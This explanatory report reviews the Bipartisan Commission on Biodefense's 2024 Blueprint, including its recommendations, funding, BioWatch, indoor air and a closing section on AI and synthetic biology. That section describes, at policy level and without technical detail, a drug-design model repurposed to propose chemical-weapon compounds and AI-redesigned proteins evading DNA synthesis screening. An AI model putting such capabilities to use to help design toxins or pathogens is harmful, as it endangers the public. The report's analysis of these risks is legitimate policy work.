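# The 2024 National Blueprint for Biodefense

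## What is the 2024 Blueprint, and why was the 2015 report revised?

*The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) is a report on how well the United States can defend itself against biological threats and what its government should change. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group of former senior US officials, released it on May 7, 2024. Its 36 recommendations are divided into 185 action items, which are specific steps, usually for Congress or a named official. It updates the Commission's October 2015 report. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans between the two reports, and the Commission regards the pandemic as proof that its first warning was right.

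Biodefense means preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from harmful biological events, whatever their cause. Someone may release a pathogen on purpose, as with the anthrax letters that killed 5 Americans and sickened 17 in 2001. A pathogen may also escape from a laboratory by accident, or a disease may arise in nature, often by passing from animals to people, as Ebola and many influenza strains have done. Treating all of these as one field makes practical sense because hospitals, laboratories and vaccine makers do much the same work each time, and in the first days nobody may know what kind of event it is. Attribution means establishing the source of an outbreak and, after an attack, who was responsible.

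### The Commission and its funders

The Commission began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. Its members wrote in their founding report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), that they had taken on the task "without a commission from Congress or the President". They have no authority over any agency, but they have standing as former senior officials and legislators. The founding co-chairs were Joe Lieberman, who sat in the Senate for 24 years, and Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security. The 2024 Blueprint's other commissioners are Donna Shalala, a former Secretary of Health and Human Services; Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader; Margaret Hamburg, who ran the Food and Drug Administration; and three former members of the House, Fred Upton, Susan Brooks and James Greenwood. Several of them once helped to run or oversee the programs they now criticize,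 and in the preface they accept a share of the blame.

The panel's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that works on global catastrophic risks, including pandemics. It gave $300,000 in April 2015, equal to half the panel's first budget, and then $1.8 million to carry the work through 2017. It reasoned that because the US government spends more on biosecurity than anyone else, even a modest grant could do a great deal if it shifted federal policy. HSToday reported that a later grant of $5.2 million brought the total to more than $13 million, and Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense General Support 2024* (2024) records another $4.6 million over two years.

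Companies that sell biodefense products have also given money. The Commission's *Sponsors / Donors* page lists the vaccine maker Bavarian Nordic as a current donor and Emergent, SIGA, Elusys Therapeutics and PharmAthene among past donors, but doesn't give amounts. In both reports, the Commission asks for full funding of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics for use against biological threats). These firms therefore stand to gain from its advice, though that isn't evidence that they shaped it.

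For most of the Commission's existence, its fiscal sponsor was the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that received donations on its behalf. In September 2025 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) announced that it would join the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, as part of its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. The Commission had nine commissioners at the time. Raj Panjabi, previously an ex officio member, became a commissioner in February 2026, according to the Atlantic Council (2026), and the former congresswoman Anna Eshoo has also joined.

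### The 2015 report and what came of it

The 2015 report made 33 recommendations, and its main diagnosis was that nobody was in charge. The country had spent almost $80 billion on biodefense between 2001 and 2014, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *U.S. Falls Dangerously Short on Biodefense*. The money went through a dozen departments and agencies with no single leader, comprehensive strategy or common budget. "No one is driving this bus," Lieberman told a Senate committee, according to CIDRAP's *Panel report recommends blueprint for fixing biodefense gaps* (2015).

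The panel wanted the Vice President to drive it. Its argument was that one department cannot give orders to another, and that only the Vice President's office could carry the President's authority over all of them in quiet years as well as in a crisis. The Vice President would review every agency's biodefense budget and lead a coordinating council at the White House. Other recommendations were more workaday:

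- a written national biodefense strategy;
- a system of hospitals graded by what they can handle, with federal health insurance payments tied to the grades;
- infection-control guidance for hospitals, ready before an outbreak;
- a plan for getting vaccines and drugs out of the national stockpile and into people;
- a replacement for BioWatch, the network of air samplers that the Department of Homeland Security has run in US cities since 2003.

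Each action item had a deadline of one, three or five years.

In March 2021, a year into the pandemic, the Commission published its own check on progress. *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) contains a tally of all 87 action items from the 2015 report, current as of that January:

| Status | Action items |
|---|---|
| Completed | 3 |
| Partial action | 56 |
| No action | 22 |
| Crisis action only | 6 |

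"Crisis action" meant an emergency step against COVID-19 that the government might drop once the pandemic passed. The Commission was grading the response to its own proposals, and its grades are loose. Nearly two thirds of the items are graded as partial action, which covers anything from a first step to near completion. The Commission graded budget authority for the Vice President as crisis action, but its explanation describes White House staff and the budget office setting biodefense priorities as usual.

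The clearest success was the National Biodefense Strategy, which the White House issued in September 2018. But the Commission found that the government had made no significant progress in carrying it out before COVID-19 appeared. The attached plan had no tasks or timelines, and the survey of federal programs that was supposed to guide spending reached the White House only in late 2020.

By 2024, parts of the first report were out of date. The country had a biodefense strategy, revised in 2022, and an estimate of its biodefense spending. The Obama and Trump administrations had both declined to put the Vice President permanently in charge, and in 2021 the Commission had conceded that the National Security Council, the President's security staff, might be "the second best choice". In the Blueprint, the Commission recommends the National Security Advisor for the job instead of the Vice President.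 The pandemic had also raised issues that the 2015 recommendations left out, including the air inside buildings.

### How the Commission wrote the Blueprint

Appendix B of the Blueprint describes the method. Staff reviewed earlier commissions' reports, scientific studies, laws, budgets and federal strategies. The Commission had held 33 public meetings since 2014, four of them specifically to inform this report, and it interviewed experts on the understanding that it would not attribute their views to their employers. It asked the same five questions as in 2015: whether US priorities are correct, whether spending matches the challenge, whether shifting existing money would be enough or new money is needed, what has produced results so far, and what else the country should be doing.

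The Commission based its recommendations on the judgment of experienced people. It used no classified information and no statistical or other quantitative methods, so it did not model how many lives each recommendation would save. This is normal for such a commission, but it matters for some of the claims below.

Lieberman died unexpectedly on March 27, 2024, before the Blueprint was published. The preface, dated April 17, still carries his name beside Ridge's. The Commission named Shalala co-chair on April 25, and on May 7 she and Ridge presented the Blueprint, with a dedication to Lieberman, at the National Press Club in Washington. They argued that the government spends heavily in each crisis and loses interest afterward. Asha George, the Commission's executive director, told Axios that "being really good at response is no longer good enough" (*Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup*,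 2024).

The Blueprint opens with a fictional speech by the chair of a congressional inquiry, set nine weeks after a biological attack on Washington and other cities on July 4, 2025. The attack has killed at least 280,000 Americans and 200,000 animals, and nobody knows who was responsible. The agent was an altered form of Nipah virus, which most American doctors and veterinarians had never seen, and it went unrecognized for more than a month. The chair lists the failures that let this happen: no warning from the intelligence agencies, no detection at the time of release, too few countermeasures in stock, unsteady public health funding, and no proper system for attributing attacks. These are largely the subjects of the chapters that follow. The chair also plans to hear from the groups that had issued warnings, including the Commission.

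The scenario shows how gaps in separate departments can combine to produce one disaster, but it deserves no weight as a forecast. The 2015 report opens with nearly the same speech, about an attack on July 4, 2016, that kills 6,053 people. The Commission's account of its method doesn't explain why the new toll is 46 times as high. The chair's fatality rate of "over 40%" in the new scenario is also odd, because 280,000 deaths among 400,000 infections would be 70 percent.

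### How serious the Commission thinks the threat is

To assess the threat of attacks by states, the Commission relies on the State Department's annual report on whether other countries comply with their arms control agreements. These include the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to the Blueprint, the department has concluded that Russia and North Korea have active offensive programs and that China and Iran may have them. On the next page, the Blueprint drops this distinction and says that all four countries "fail to comply" with the treaty.

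The State Department's 2024 finding on China, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, concerns research with potential weapons uses, "including possible development of toxins for military purposes". This is a serious suspicion, but not a finding that China has such weapons. A year later, the U.S. State Department (2025) named the same four countries and, according to The Washington Times (2025), repeated its earlier concerns about what China has failed to disclose.

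The evidence on terrorists is thinner. The Commission cites reports that al-Qaeda pursued several agents and that the Islamic State has the tools and knowledge to make weapons, and it argues that advances in biotechnology are lowering the skill required. The contrary view is that such groups lack the organization and expertise to carry out a large attack. This view appears in the scenario just after the fictional attack has proved it wrong, but a fictional attack is not evidence against it.

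The Commission cites accidental escapes of anthrax from a Soviet laboratory in 1979 and a US Army site in 2015, and of Brucella, a bacterium, from a plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. It leaves open whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan. It also notes that laboratories reported at least 170 accidental releases of select agents, the pathogens and toxins under the strictest federal control, in 2022. It does not say how many people fell ill as a result, so the figure is a better measure of lapses in containment than of danger to the public.

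The other figures concern Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which have the highest level of containment and handle the deadliest pathogens. The Commission counts 59 in 23 countries in 2021 and 69 in 27 countries by 2023, and calls the increase significant. But the 69 include 15 that were only planned and 3 under construction, which leaves 51 in operation. The increase is real only if the 2021 count also included unfinished sites; if all 59 were operating, the number in use fell.

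Natural disease has by far the longest record of deaths. The Commission says seasonal influenza kills 400,000 people a year worldwide and killed 7.6 million in the 18 years between the anthrax letters and COVID-19, although 18 years at that rate comes to 7.2 million. It also says that more than half of the outbreaks since 1980 came from diseases that originate in animals, and that rising population, travel, farming and changes in land use bring people into more contact with them. This is the firmest part of the assessment because it relies on events that have happened many times, not on guesses about anyone's intentions.

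### Would the 2015 recommendations have made COVID-19 less deadly?

In the Blueprint's first paragraph, the co-chairs write, "We know now" that COVID-19 "would not have taken such a deadly toll" if the country had promptly carried out the 2015 report's 33 recommendations. On the next page, they attribute over one million deaths to "apathy, inability to focus, and poor prioritization".

The Commission was less sure in 2021. In *Biodefense in Crisis*, it made the smaller claim that the country would have been "much better prepared", and wrote that "we will never know" what full implementation of the 2018 strategy might have done for the response. But the same report also said that adopting the recommendations would have greatly helped to keep COVID-19 from becoming a pandemic, which is as strong as any claim in the Blueprint. The Commission's certainty in 2024 did not come from a new calculation.

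The 2015 report's recommendations, if carried out, would probably have improved the response to COVID-19. The Commission found that hospitals improvised individually, that they went many months without standard guidance on infection control for the disease, and that states were not ready to distribute vaccine doses when they arrived. The 2015 report had a recommendation on each of these points.

The Commission's own reports give several reasons to doubt that carrying out the 2015 recommendations would have had a large and certain effect on the pandemic response. The slowest action items had a five-year deadline, which ran out in October 2020, well into the pandemic. A version of the central recommendation was also tried. President Trump put Vice President Pence in charge of the response on February 26, 2020, and the Commission still described that response as "often disorganized and contradictory".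 The Commission answers that Pence came in late, for one disease only, and without added authority over the other White House councils. That is fair, but it means that the full recommendation remains untested. With the 2018 strategy, the government adopted one of the recommendations but did little with it before the virus came.

None of the 33 recommendations in the 2015 report dealt with indoor air or other routes of infection inside buildings, the neglect of which, the Blueprint says, "likely resulted in significant loss of life". The Blueprint also calls public trust "paramount" to biodefense but leaves the subject for later work. Vaccine development, the most successful part of the response, beat even the most optimistic forecasts, although the government had carried out little of the 2015 report.

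The 2021 wording is therefore preferable. The country would very probably have been better prepared, and some people who died would have lived. The Commission has no basis for saying whether they would have numbered in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands.

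## What do the 36 recommendations ask the government to change?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense arranged the Blueprint's 36 recommendations in six chapters, which run from who should be in charge to how to clean up after an outbreak.

| Chapter | Recommendations | Action items | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1–4 | 24 | White House, national strategy, budget, Congress |
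| Intelligence, attribution, and deterrence | 5–10 | 21 | Foreign weapons programs, tracing attacks, select agents, AI |
| Science and technology | 11–18 | 42 | Apollo Program, indoor air, vaccines and drugs, space |
| Preparedness | 19–27 | 49 | Stockpiles, hospitals, public health staff, agriculture |
| Detection and surveillance | 28–31 | 23 | BioWatch, diagnostic tests, health data |
| Response, recovery, and mitigation | 32–36 | 26 | Ambulance crews, emergency money, laboratories, clean-up |

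The total of 185 action items includes some double counting. All 15 items under Recommendation 11, the Apollo Program for Biodefense, refer to items elsewhere in the Blueprint. That leaves 170 distinct items, still nearly twice the 87 in the 2015 report. About 100 of the 170 need action from Congress, usually an amendment to a named law. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads are responsible for most of the rest.

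The Commission does not rank its 36 recommendations. It expected complaints about the number and says it included the ones "we thought most important at this time". It accepts that the government cannot carry out all of them at once. In the executive summary, it highlights six subjects (White House leadership, the national strategy, indoor air, medical countermeasures, critical infrastructure and BioWatch) but doesn't say which should come first if money is short. The Blueprint doesn't estimate how many lives each recommendation would save, so an official with a fixed budget can't use it to choose between, say, better ventilation in schools and more vaccine in the stockpile.

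The recommendations are also difficult to carry out because they require so much legislation. On the day of the launch, Axios judged that sweeping reforms faced "long odds", since a pandemic preparedness package was already stuck in Congress. Al Mauroni later reviewed another group's proposals in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?* and saw "little to no desire by Congress" to change anything in this area. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense tried to make the work easier by naming the law to amend in many action items and by publishing a companion handbook, *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024), which sets out hearings on all 36 recommendations.

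### White House leadership

By the Commission's count, 15 departments, nine independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution have a role in biodefense. Presidents have tried to coordinate these 25 bodies from the White House, but the arrangements keep changing. George W. Bush had a special assistant for health and biodefense. Barack Obama dropped the post after the 2009 influenza pandemic, appointed a temporary Ebola coordinator a few years later, and then set up a directorate in the National Security Council. Donald Trump closed the directorate and later appointed a temporary coordinator for COVID-19. Joe Biden brought the directorate back in 2021. Congress then created a separate Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The Commission thinks that splitting the work between the two offices made coordination harder.

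The Commission wants Congress to amend the National Security Act of 1947 to put the National Security Advisor in charge of biodefense, with a new deputy to do the daily work and oversee a permanent directorate. The advisor would carry out the National Biodefense Strategy, arrange at least one national exercise a year, and report on the government's performance after every large biological event. Every four years, the advisor would also review all 25 bodies and send Congress a revised strategy. Each body would write its own strategy showing how it would support the national one.

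The 2015 report recommended giving this job to the Vice President, who has more standing than the National Security Advisor because the Vice President is elected and the President cannot dismiss someone in that office. The National Security Advisor is on the President's staff. But under the new proposal, biodefense would get a senior official who works on nothing else, in an office that already deals with hostile states. Asha George told Axios that the subject has "too many national security implications" for the advisor not to take charge.

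With the work centralized, a National Security Advisor who is busy with a war will have little time for hospital guidelines. Having a deputy is a reasonable way to address that problem. The proposal also centralizes less than it seems to. The Commission complains that two White House offices share the work, yet it would keep both and give the pandemic office more duties. The science office would coordinate research, and the National Economic Council would handle the biotechnology economy. The advisor would coordinate all of them and give departments guidance on their budgets, but could not overrule a cabinet secretary.

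Putting an office into law also does not guarantee its survival. Congress had created the pandemic office by statute, but Axios reported that Trump, then a candidate, had told Time magazine he would probably disband it.

### The budget and Congress

The government had no regular figure for its biodefense spending until January 2023, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the President's budget, reported about $12 billion for fiscal year 2022 across 16 departments and agencies. Outside groups had earlier estimated about $6 billion a year. The Commission points out that people who add up biodefense budgets disagree on what to include, so the difference doesn't show that spending doubled. OMB's tally lacked a breakdown by department and a comparison with the tasks in the national strategy, so nobody could use it to find gaps or duplication.

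The Commission recommends that OMB send Congress a single biodefense budget request each year, with results for each program, an explanation of how the program serves the strategy, and a five-year spending plan. One senior OMB official would manage the whole portfolio. Agencies could request money in advance for programs that need steady funding over several years, as they do for many weapons programs.

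This would make the spending easier to see, but Congress would still decide it piece by piece. The Blueprint's text counts 32 congressional committees with authority over biodefense, while its table lists 33. The Commission does not ask any of them to give up jurisdiction. It recommends instead that:

- House and Senate leaders set up a joint working group at the start of each Congress;
- every committee with a role hold a classified briefing on biological threats at the start of each session;
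- those committees give a subcommittee responsibility for biodefense, with at least one hearing a year;
- appropriators follow the unified request "to the best of their ability".

The working group would consist of the chair and senior minority member of each committee, or their delegates, for a total of 66 people. This plan adds a layer to the system the Commission criticizes, though the Commission had good reason to avoid a fight over jurisdiction, which committee chairs rarely surrender.

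The Commission does not add up the cost of its recommendations. Three of them alone are expensive: at least $10 billion for state and territorial stockpiles, at least $10 billion for a public health emergency fund to which Congress has not explicitly appropriated money since 1993, and about $10 billion a year for the Apollo Program, which would add roughly 80 percent to the 2022 total. The Commission responds that COVID-19 cost trillions. That is a strong argument for spending more if the money makes another such pandemic much less likely or much less harmful, but it doesn't show which of the three is worth the money.

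### Medical countermeasures and the Apollo Program

Few companies will develop a drug for a disease that almost nobody has. For many medical countermeasures the federal government is the only customer, so whether they exist depends on its budget. The Commission describes a cycle of panic and neglect, in which Congress votes emergency money when H1N1 influenza, Ebola, Zika or COVID-19 arrives and then lets the funding lapse. In 2020, nearly two months of disagreement between Congress and the White House delayed the emergency money for COVID-19. The Commission also says that the government's failure to keep funding work on the related SARS and MERS viruses slowed COVID-19 vaccine research. It says this may have led to tens of thousands of deaths, but gives no calculation for that number.

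Project BioShield, created in 2004, partly solved this problem. It began with several years of guaranteed money to buy countermeasures, which gave companies some confidence that they would have a buyer when they finished. When that money ran out, Congress switched to annual appropriations. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the responsible agency within the health department, pays for late-stage development and says it needs more than these appropriations have provided.

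The Commission wants a ten-year advance appropriation for BioShield's purchasing fund and full funding for related programs. It also wants the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which pays for early research, to show Congress each year how its projects will move to BARDA. A smaller proposal would end OMB's review of BioShield purchases. Congress abolished that review in 2016, but the Commission says BARDA still has to seek OMB's approval and wait at least ten days.

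Ten-year funding commits future members of Congress to priorities that may turn out to be wrong. The Commission partly accepts this objection and says Congress should keep some flexibility and a cap on advance funding. That seems a fair compromise, since a company deciding whether to begin a ten-year project can't rely much on a one-year budget.

The Blueprint proposes developing vaccines before anyone knows which virus will cause the next pandemic. Scientists keep finding new viruses that infect people, but the number of families these viruses belong to has leveled off at 26. Viruses in one family tend to share features that a vaccine or drug can target. The health department would therefore choose at least one "prototype" virus from each family and develop a vaccine candidate against it. If the prototype already causes disease somewhere, the vaccine would go through full clinical trials.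 Otherwise, it would go through only Phase 1, a small trial that mainly tests safety. If a new virus from the same family appeared, researchers could start from a design they had already tried in people.

This plan wouldn't produce 26 finished vaccines, because a Phase 1 trial cannot show that a vaccine prevents disease. A vaccine against one member of a virus family also may not work against another. The plan covers only viruses, so it would do nothing about anthrax or plague, which are bacterial. Separate items cover drugs that work against several viruses, needle-free vaccines, and factories that can switch quickly between products.

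These projects form the core of the Apollo Program for Biodefense, which the Commission first proposed in 2021. The program would cost about $10 billion a year for ten years. By the end, the country should be able to trace any new pathogen from its source, get rapid tests to every household and farm within days, treat patients with drugs that are already available, and produce and distribute vaccines in weeks. A chart in the Blueprint compares the $100 billion total with the cost of other national projects, including the original Apollo program, which cost about $280 billion in today's money.

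In the preface, the co-chairs write that the United States and its partners can "eliminate pandemics entirely in 10 years" by carrying out the program, and that this is more achievable now than a Moon landing was in 1961. On the previous page, they write that some future pandemics will "inevitably" be worse than COVID-19. The two statements are consistent only if the second describes what would happen without the program.

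The comparison with the Moon landing also makes the goal look easier than it is. Apollo succeeded once it had landed a crew and brought it home, whereas the new program would have to stop every dangerous outbreak, in every country, for good, and would depend on people agreeing to take tests and vaccines. The campaign to eradicate smallpox, which is on the same chart, is a better comparison. It took from 1967 to 1979, against a single disease for which a good vaccine already existed. The research could well make pandemics rarer and less deadly, which would be enough to justify a large program, but the Commission doesn't have the evidence to promise an end to them.

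### BioWatch

BioWatch draws air through filters in a few dozen cities. Workers collect the filters by hand and take them to public health laboratories, which test them for the genetic material of selected pathogens. The Commission says the method had not changed in 20 years, and lists its faults:

- a warning can take up to 36 hours;
- detection depends on the wind blowing the right way;
- the test can't show whether the organisms were alive;
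- it can't separate harmful pathogens from similar bacteria that are normally in the air;
- it misses anything that isn't on the list.

After a positive result, federal agencies often disagree about what to do and don't always consult the local officials who would have to act. The Commission calls the present system "a waste of money", and the Department of Homeland Security has tried twice to buy a better one.

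Its remedy is a series of deadlines, drawn as a decision tree. The department would have to do the following:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Obtain current threat information and redefine the mission | 30 days |
| Write new requirements with local officials and scientists | 60 days |
| Identify replacement technologies and choose locations | 90 days |
| Acquire at least three suitable technologies | 180 days |
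| Send them to the cities, practice with them and make new agreements with laboratories | 1 year |
| Remove the old equipment and end the laboratory contracts | 18 months |

If the department misses any step, the Blueprint recommends that Congress end BioWatch immediately and spend the money on long-term research. This threat is meant to prevent another failed replacement from dragging on for years. But the decision tree's deadlines conflict with the recommendation they illustrate, which gives the department 180 days to redefine the mission. If the department took all 180 days, it would already have failed the tree's 30-day test.

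According to the Commission, some local officials would rather keep BioWatch because they think a system that might work under limited conditions is better than none. Others doubt the technology but fear losing the federal money that comes with it. The Commission answers in its executive summary that the replacement can use technologies "already known to work", but it is less confident in the report's chapters. Its best example is SIGMA+, a detection system from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that some cities already use. The Commission says that SIGMA+ performs far better than BioWatch but "still needs improvement", and that its development stopped when federal support ended in 2023. It also recommends prototype trials and outside reviews, which are sensible precautions but hard to fit into a schedule that allows 180 days to acquire three working systems.

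### Indoor air

American building codes deal with fire, earthquakes and floods, and the Clean Air Act has greatly improved the air outdoors. The Commission argues that the government has done far less to keep disease from spreading inside buildings. It cites an estimate that better filtration and ventilation can cut transmission of COVID-19 by 80 percent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued new ventilation guidance in May 2023, but public bodies and companies struggled to apply it.

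Cleaner air works before anyone has detected an outbreak, and it doesn't require people to change their behavior. It should also help against many airborne diseases, including seasonal ones, so spending on it would do some good even if no pandemic came.

The Commission recommends a research plan, led by the health department, including ways to measure how well different technologies work. A second program would develop the technologies and write model standards for building codes. Congress would then require states and localities to update their codes for new buildings to receive federal homeland security grants. It would also create a grant program to help them, and would pay to refit federal buildings. An amendment to the Clean Air Act would direct the health department to set health-based standards for indoor air, covering ventilation and tools such as germicidal ultraviolet light.

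These changes could be very expensive, and the Commission doesn't estimate their cost. Codes for new buildings would take decades to reach most schools and offices, and refitting old buildings is expensive. Tying the codes to homeland security grants would give the federal government influence over a matter that states and cities normally control, but a state that refused could lose money for counterterrorism. The standards are due one year after the law passes, perhaps before the research could show what they should be. The 80 percent figure doesn't settle the question, because the Commission doesn't say what kinds of building or equipment it applies to. The government could reasonably start with the research and the work on federal buildings, then set binding standards later.

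### The other recommendations

The intelligence agencies gave biological threats four sentences in their 2023 public threat assessment. The Commission wants a National Intelligence Manager for biological threats and more scientists on staff. It also wants Congress to make Section 702 permanent. This law lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, and it lapses unless Congress renews it. The Commission cites as evidence that about 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing contains Section 702 information, but it doesn't say how much of that concerns biology. It also doesn't address the main argument for an expiry date, which is that it forces Congress to review the program.

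On attribution, the Commission notes that eight intelligence bodies examined the origin of COVID-19 and still disagree. Four lean toward a natural origin, two lean toward a laboratory origin, and two are undecided. The Commission recommends a formal process for weighing such evidence and deciding what to do, with agreed roles for each department. It would also give the FBI control of the national laboratory that analyzes samples from suspected attacks. Better procedures would help a President act on uncertain evidence, though the United States would still lack any data that other governments withhold.

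The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold 68 listed pathogens and toxins. The Commission calls the program increasingly obsolete because new techniques can produce dangerous organisms that aren't on any list. It asks for a review that would consider rules based on an organism's characteristics. Other items in the chapter cover synthesis screening and AI.

Many of the preparedness recommendations return to problems identified in 2015. The Commission again proposes a graded hospital system, in which every hospital would have to recognize dangerous infections, stabilize patients within 48 hours and send the hardest cases to better-equipped centers. First responders could volunteer to receive anthrax vaccine that is close to its expiry date; the government loses hundreds of thousands of these doses a month. States would agree in advance to share data with the CDC, which spent months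 of the pandemic negotiating with them one by one.

Agriculture gets a lot of attention in the Blueprint despite its small biodefense budget. The national stockpile for animal diseases received about $6 million in fiscal year 2023, against $965 million for the one for people, although the avian influenza outbreak of 2014–15 cost the economy an estimated $3.3 billion. The Commission asks for a new assistant secretary at the Department of Agriculture, more money for the animal stockpile, and research on plant diseases.

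Under Recommendation 15, Congress would give legal authority to the NASA office that tries to keep spacecraft from carrying microbes to other worlds or back to Earth, and NASA would set up a planetary biodefense board. The Commission admits that this may sound far-fetched, and George told Axios that it doesn't mean spending "the entire national budget" on the problem. The two steps are a cheap and sensible precaution for missions that return samples. The Commission also says it cannot rule out countries using biological weapons against their rivals in space, but offers no evidence that any country has considered it.

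## What does the Blueprint say about AI and synthetic biology, and how has it held up?

Of the Blueprint's 36 recommendations, only Recommendation 10 is about AI, and it has three action items. A separate item, 8d, covers synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA run on orders and customers. Both respond to the concern that new tools are reducing the skill a person needs to make a biological weapon. None of the 33 recommendations in the 2015 report was about AI. The Commission took up the subject later, after public meetings in 2019 and 2021 on the overlap between computing and biology.

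### From DNA synthesis to automated laboratories

The Blueprint's argument starts with synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts or whole organisms. In 2016, Canadian researchers recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from its DNA sequence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concludes that others could use such research to make a weapon from scratch. It also expects benchtop DNA synthesizers to spread. Older machines were large and expensive, took training to use, and made only short pieces of DNA. Manufacturers want new ones to be cheap, require no background in biology, and print complete genomes.

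The Commission says AI reduces how much tacit knowledge a person needs for laboratory work. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions rarely capture. AI can also help to engineer an organism, though it helps more with the design than with building and testing. Cloud laboratories, where machines run experiments from instructions that customers send over the internet, could then do the physical work. The Commission thinks malicious people "may soon" be able to design, build and test a pathogen without doing any laboratory work themselves, which could allow many more people to cause a catastrophe.

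Some of these steps are better supported than others. The horsepox team were professional scientists, so their work shows that people with enough skill can make a virus without a sample of it, but not that amateurs can. In an endnote, the Commission accepts that producing biological weapons still takes laboratories, trained staff and people who know how to use the weapons. The Commission also says that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, could let a malicious customer work undetected. It doesn't explain how, and these laboratories can check who their customers are and keep records of what they ask for.

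### What recommendation 10 would do

The Commission wants Congress to amend the 2021 defense authorization act and give new duties to the interagency committee of the National AI Initiative, the federal program that coordinates AI work across departments. The committee would:

- identify the risks that arise where AI and the life sciences meet, and the regulatory issues they raise;
- write a framework for assessing those risks, update it every year, and send it to Congress with the current assessments;
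- send Congress a yearly strategy for reducing the risks.

The strategy would cover human monitoring of AI, cooperation with private companies, and regulatory ways of "restricting the use of potentially dangerous biological research in large language models", the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such a restriction could mean keeping the research out of training data or stopping a finished model from using it in answers.

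Either choice has drawbacks. An expert committee wrote in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that leaving out data on harmful agents may make a model worse at useful work such as vaccine design. The committee also heard from vaccine researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold3, a program that predicts protein structures, for work on mpox. They waited several weeks for access because the developers had planned to block certain viral sequences. The Commission leaves such choices to the interagency committee.

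Recommendation 10 puts no duties on AI developers, such as testing a model before releasing it, protecting it from theft, or reporting misuse. It also sets no date for the first assessment, although many other items in the Blueprint have deadlines of 180 days or a year.

Starting with an assessment was defensible in April 2024, when there was little evidence to base rules on. The choice of committee is harder to defend, because the Commission wants the National Security Advisor to lead biodefense but assigns this work to a committee on AI and gives the advisor no part in it.

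### Synthesis screening

Screening happens at the point where a digital design becomes physical material. The seller compares the order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the buyer is legitimate. Most large sellers already do this under the voluntary standards of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009.

Under item 8d, the White House science office would update a national screening framework every four years, with requirements at least as strict as current best practice. The health department would keep a list of verified vendors and give the FBI information about sellers and users to help with attribution. Congress would amend five laws so that anyone with a federal grant involving synthetic DNA or RNA had to buy from a company that follows the framework. The company would have to screen orders and customers,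 keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders. The White House issued a framework with a similar purchasing rule the same month the Commission finished the Blueprint.

This proposal is more practical than recommendation 10 because it gives sellers a commercial reason to screen. But a buyer without federal money could still go to a seller that doesn't screen. It also doesn't mention benchtop machines or cloud laboratories, though both are important to the Commission's argument. Someone who owns a benchtop machine doesn't need to order from a seller. The National Academies committee suggests that manufacturers check their customers and build screening software into the machines.

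The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's four-year timetable also leaves a long time between updates. A framework issued in 2024 would not be due for revision until 2028. Screening relies largely on resemblance to known sequences, and AI tools can design new ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned that current screening tools might not detect them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later update to its proposals, cites an October 2025 study in *Science* in which researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and most commercial screening programs failed to detect the new sequences.

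### AI for defense

The Blueprint also supports some defensive uses of AI, though they are scattered and small. The Food and Drug Administration would use AI-based models to help authorize medical products faster, especially in an emergency, and would monitor the results. The Postal Inspection Service would invest in technologies such as machine learning to analyze evidence from suspicious mail. The Commission says COVID-19 showed the value of using AI to analyze large biological datasets.

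The National Academies committee gives a better idea of what AI could add. About six weeks after the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence was released in early 2020, researchers published the structure of the protein that the vaccines target. AI tools could now predict a similar structure in hours. That would save time at the start of vaccine development, though researchers would still have to run clinical trials and companies would have to make the doses.

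The committee also thinks AI designs are much easier to turn into working antibodies than into working viruses, because an antibody is a single protein and a virus is a complex system. This difference helps people who develop treatments, but it would also help someone trying to make a toxin, since many toxins are proteins too.

### The evidence in the Blueprint

The Commission's boldest claim about AI is that people can now use openly available AI and large language models to help develop new pathogens and biological weapons. As an example, it describes researchers who changed a setting in an AI model for drug development and found that the model could produce compounds for existing and novel chemical weapons. The Commission cites a 2022 paper by Urbina and colleagues, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

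The example shows that a small change can turn a tool for designing medicines into one for designing poisons, but not that AI can help anyone develop a biological weapon. Unlike a chemical compound, a pathogen has to infect a host, multiply and, to cause an epidemic, spread. The model also produced only designs, which someone would still have to make and test. And a drug-design model can't talk a beginner through laboratory work as a chatbot can, so the example is little evidence about tacit knowledge.

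In this part of the Blueprint, the Commission also cites a 2014 report on big data and a 2020 paper on AI and biotechnology by Cassidy Nelson and John O'Brien, the Commission's research principal. Both came out before ChatGPT, so none of the three sources tests a modern language model. The Commission gives no citation for its statement that AI reduces the need for tacit knowledge. This was a reasonable concern in 2024, but the Commission presented it as an established fact.

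### What later studies found

The National Academies committee examined whether AI tools could design molecules such as proteins and toxins, make existing pathogens more virulent, or design a new virus from scratch. It found that the tools could already design simple molecules. It concluded that they could not design and help build a new virus capable of causing an epidemic, because scientists understand too little about what makes a pathogen virulent and have too little good data to train models on. Even a good design would need to be tested in experiments.

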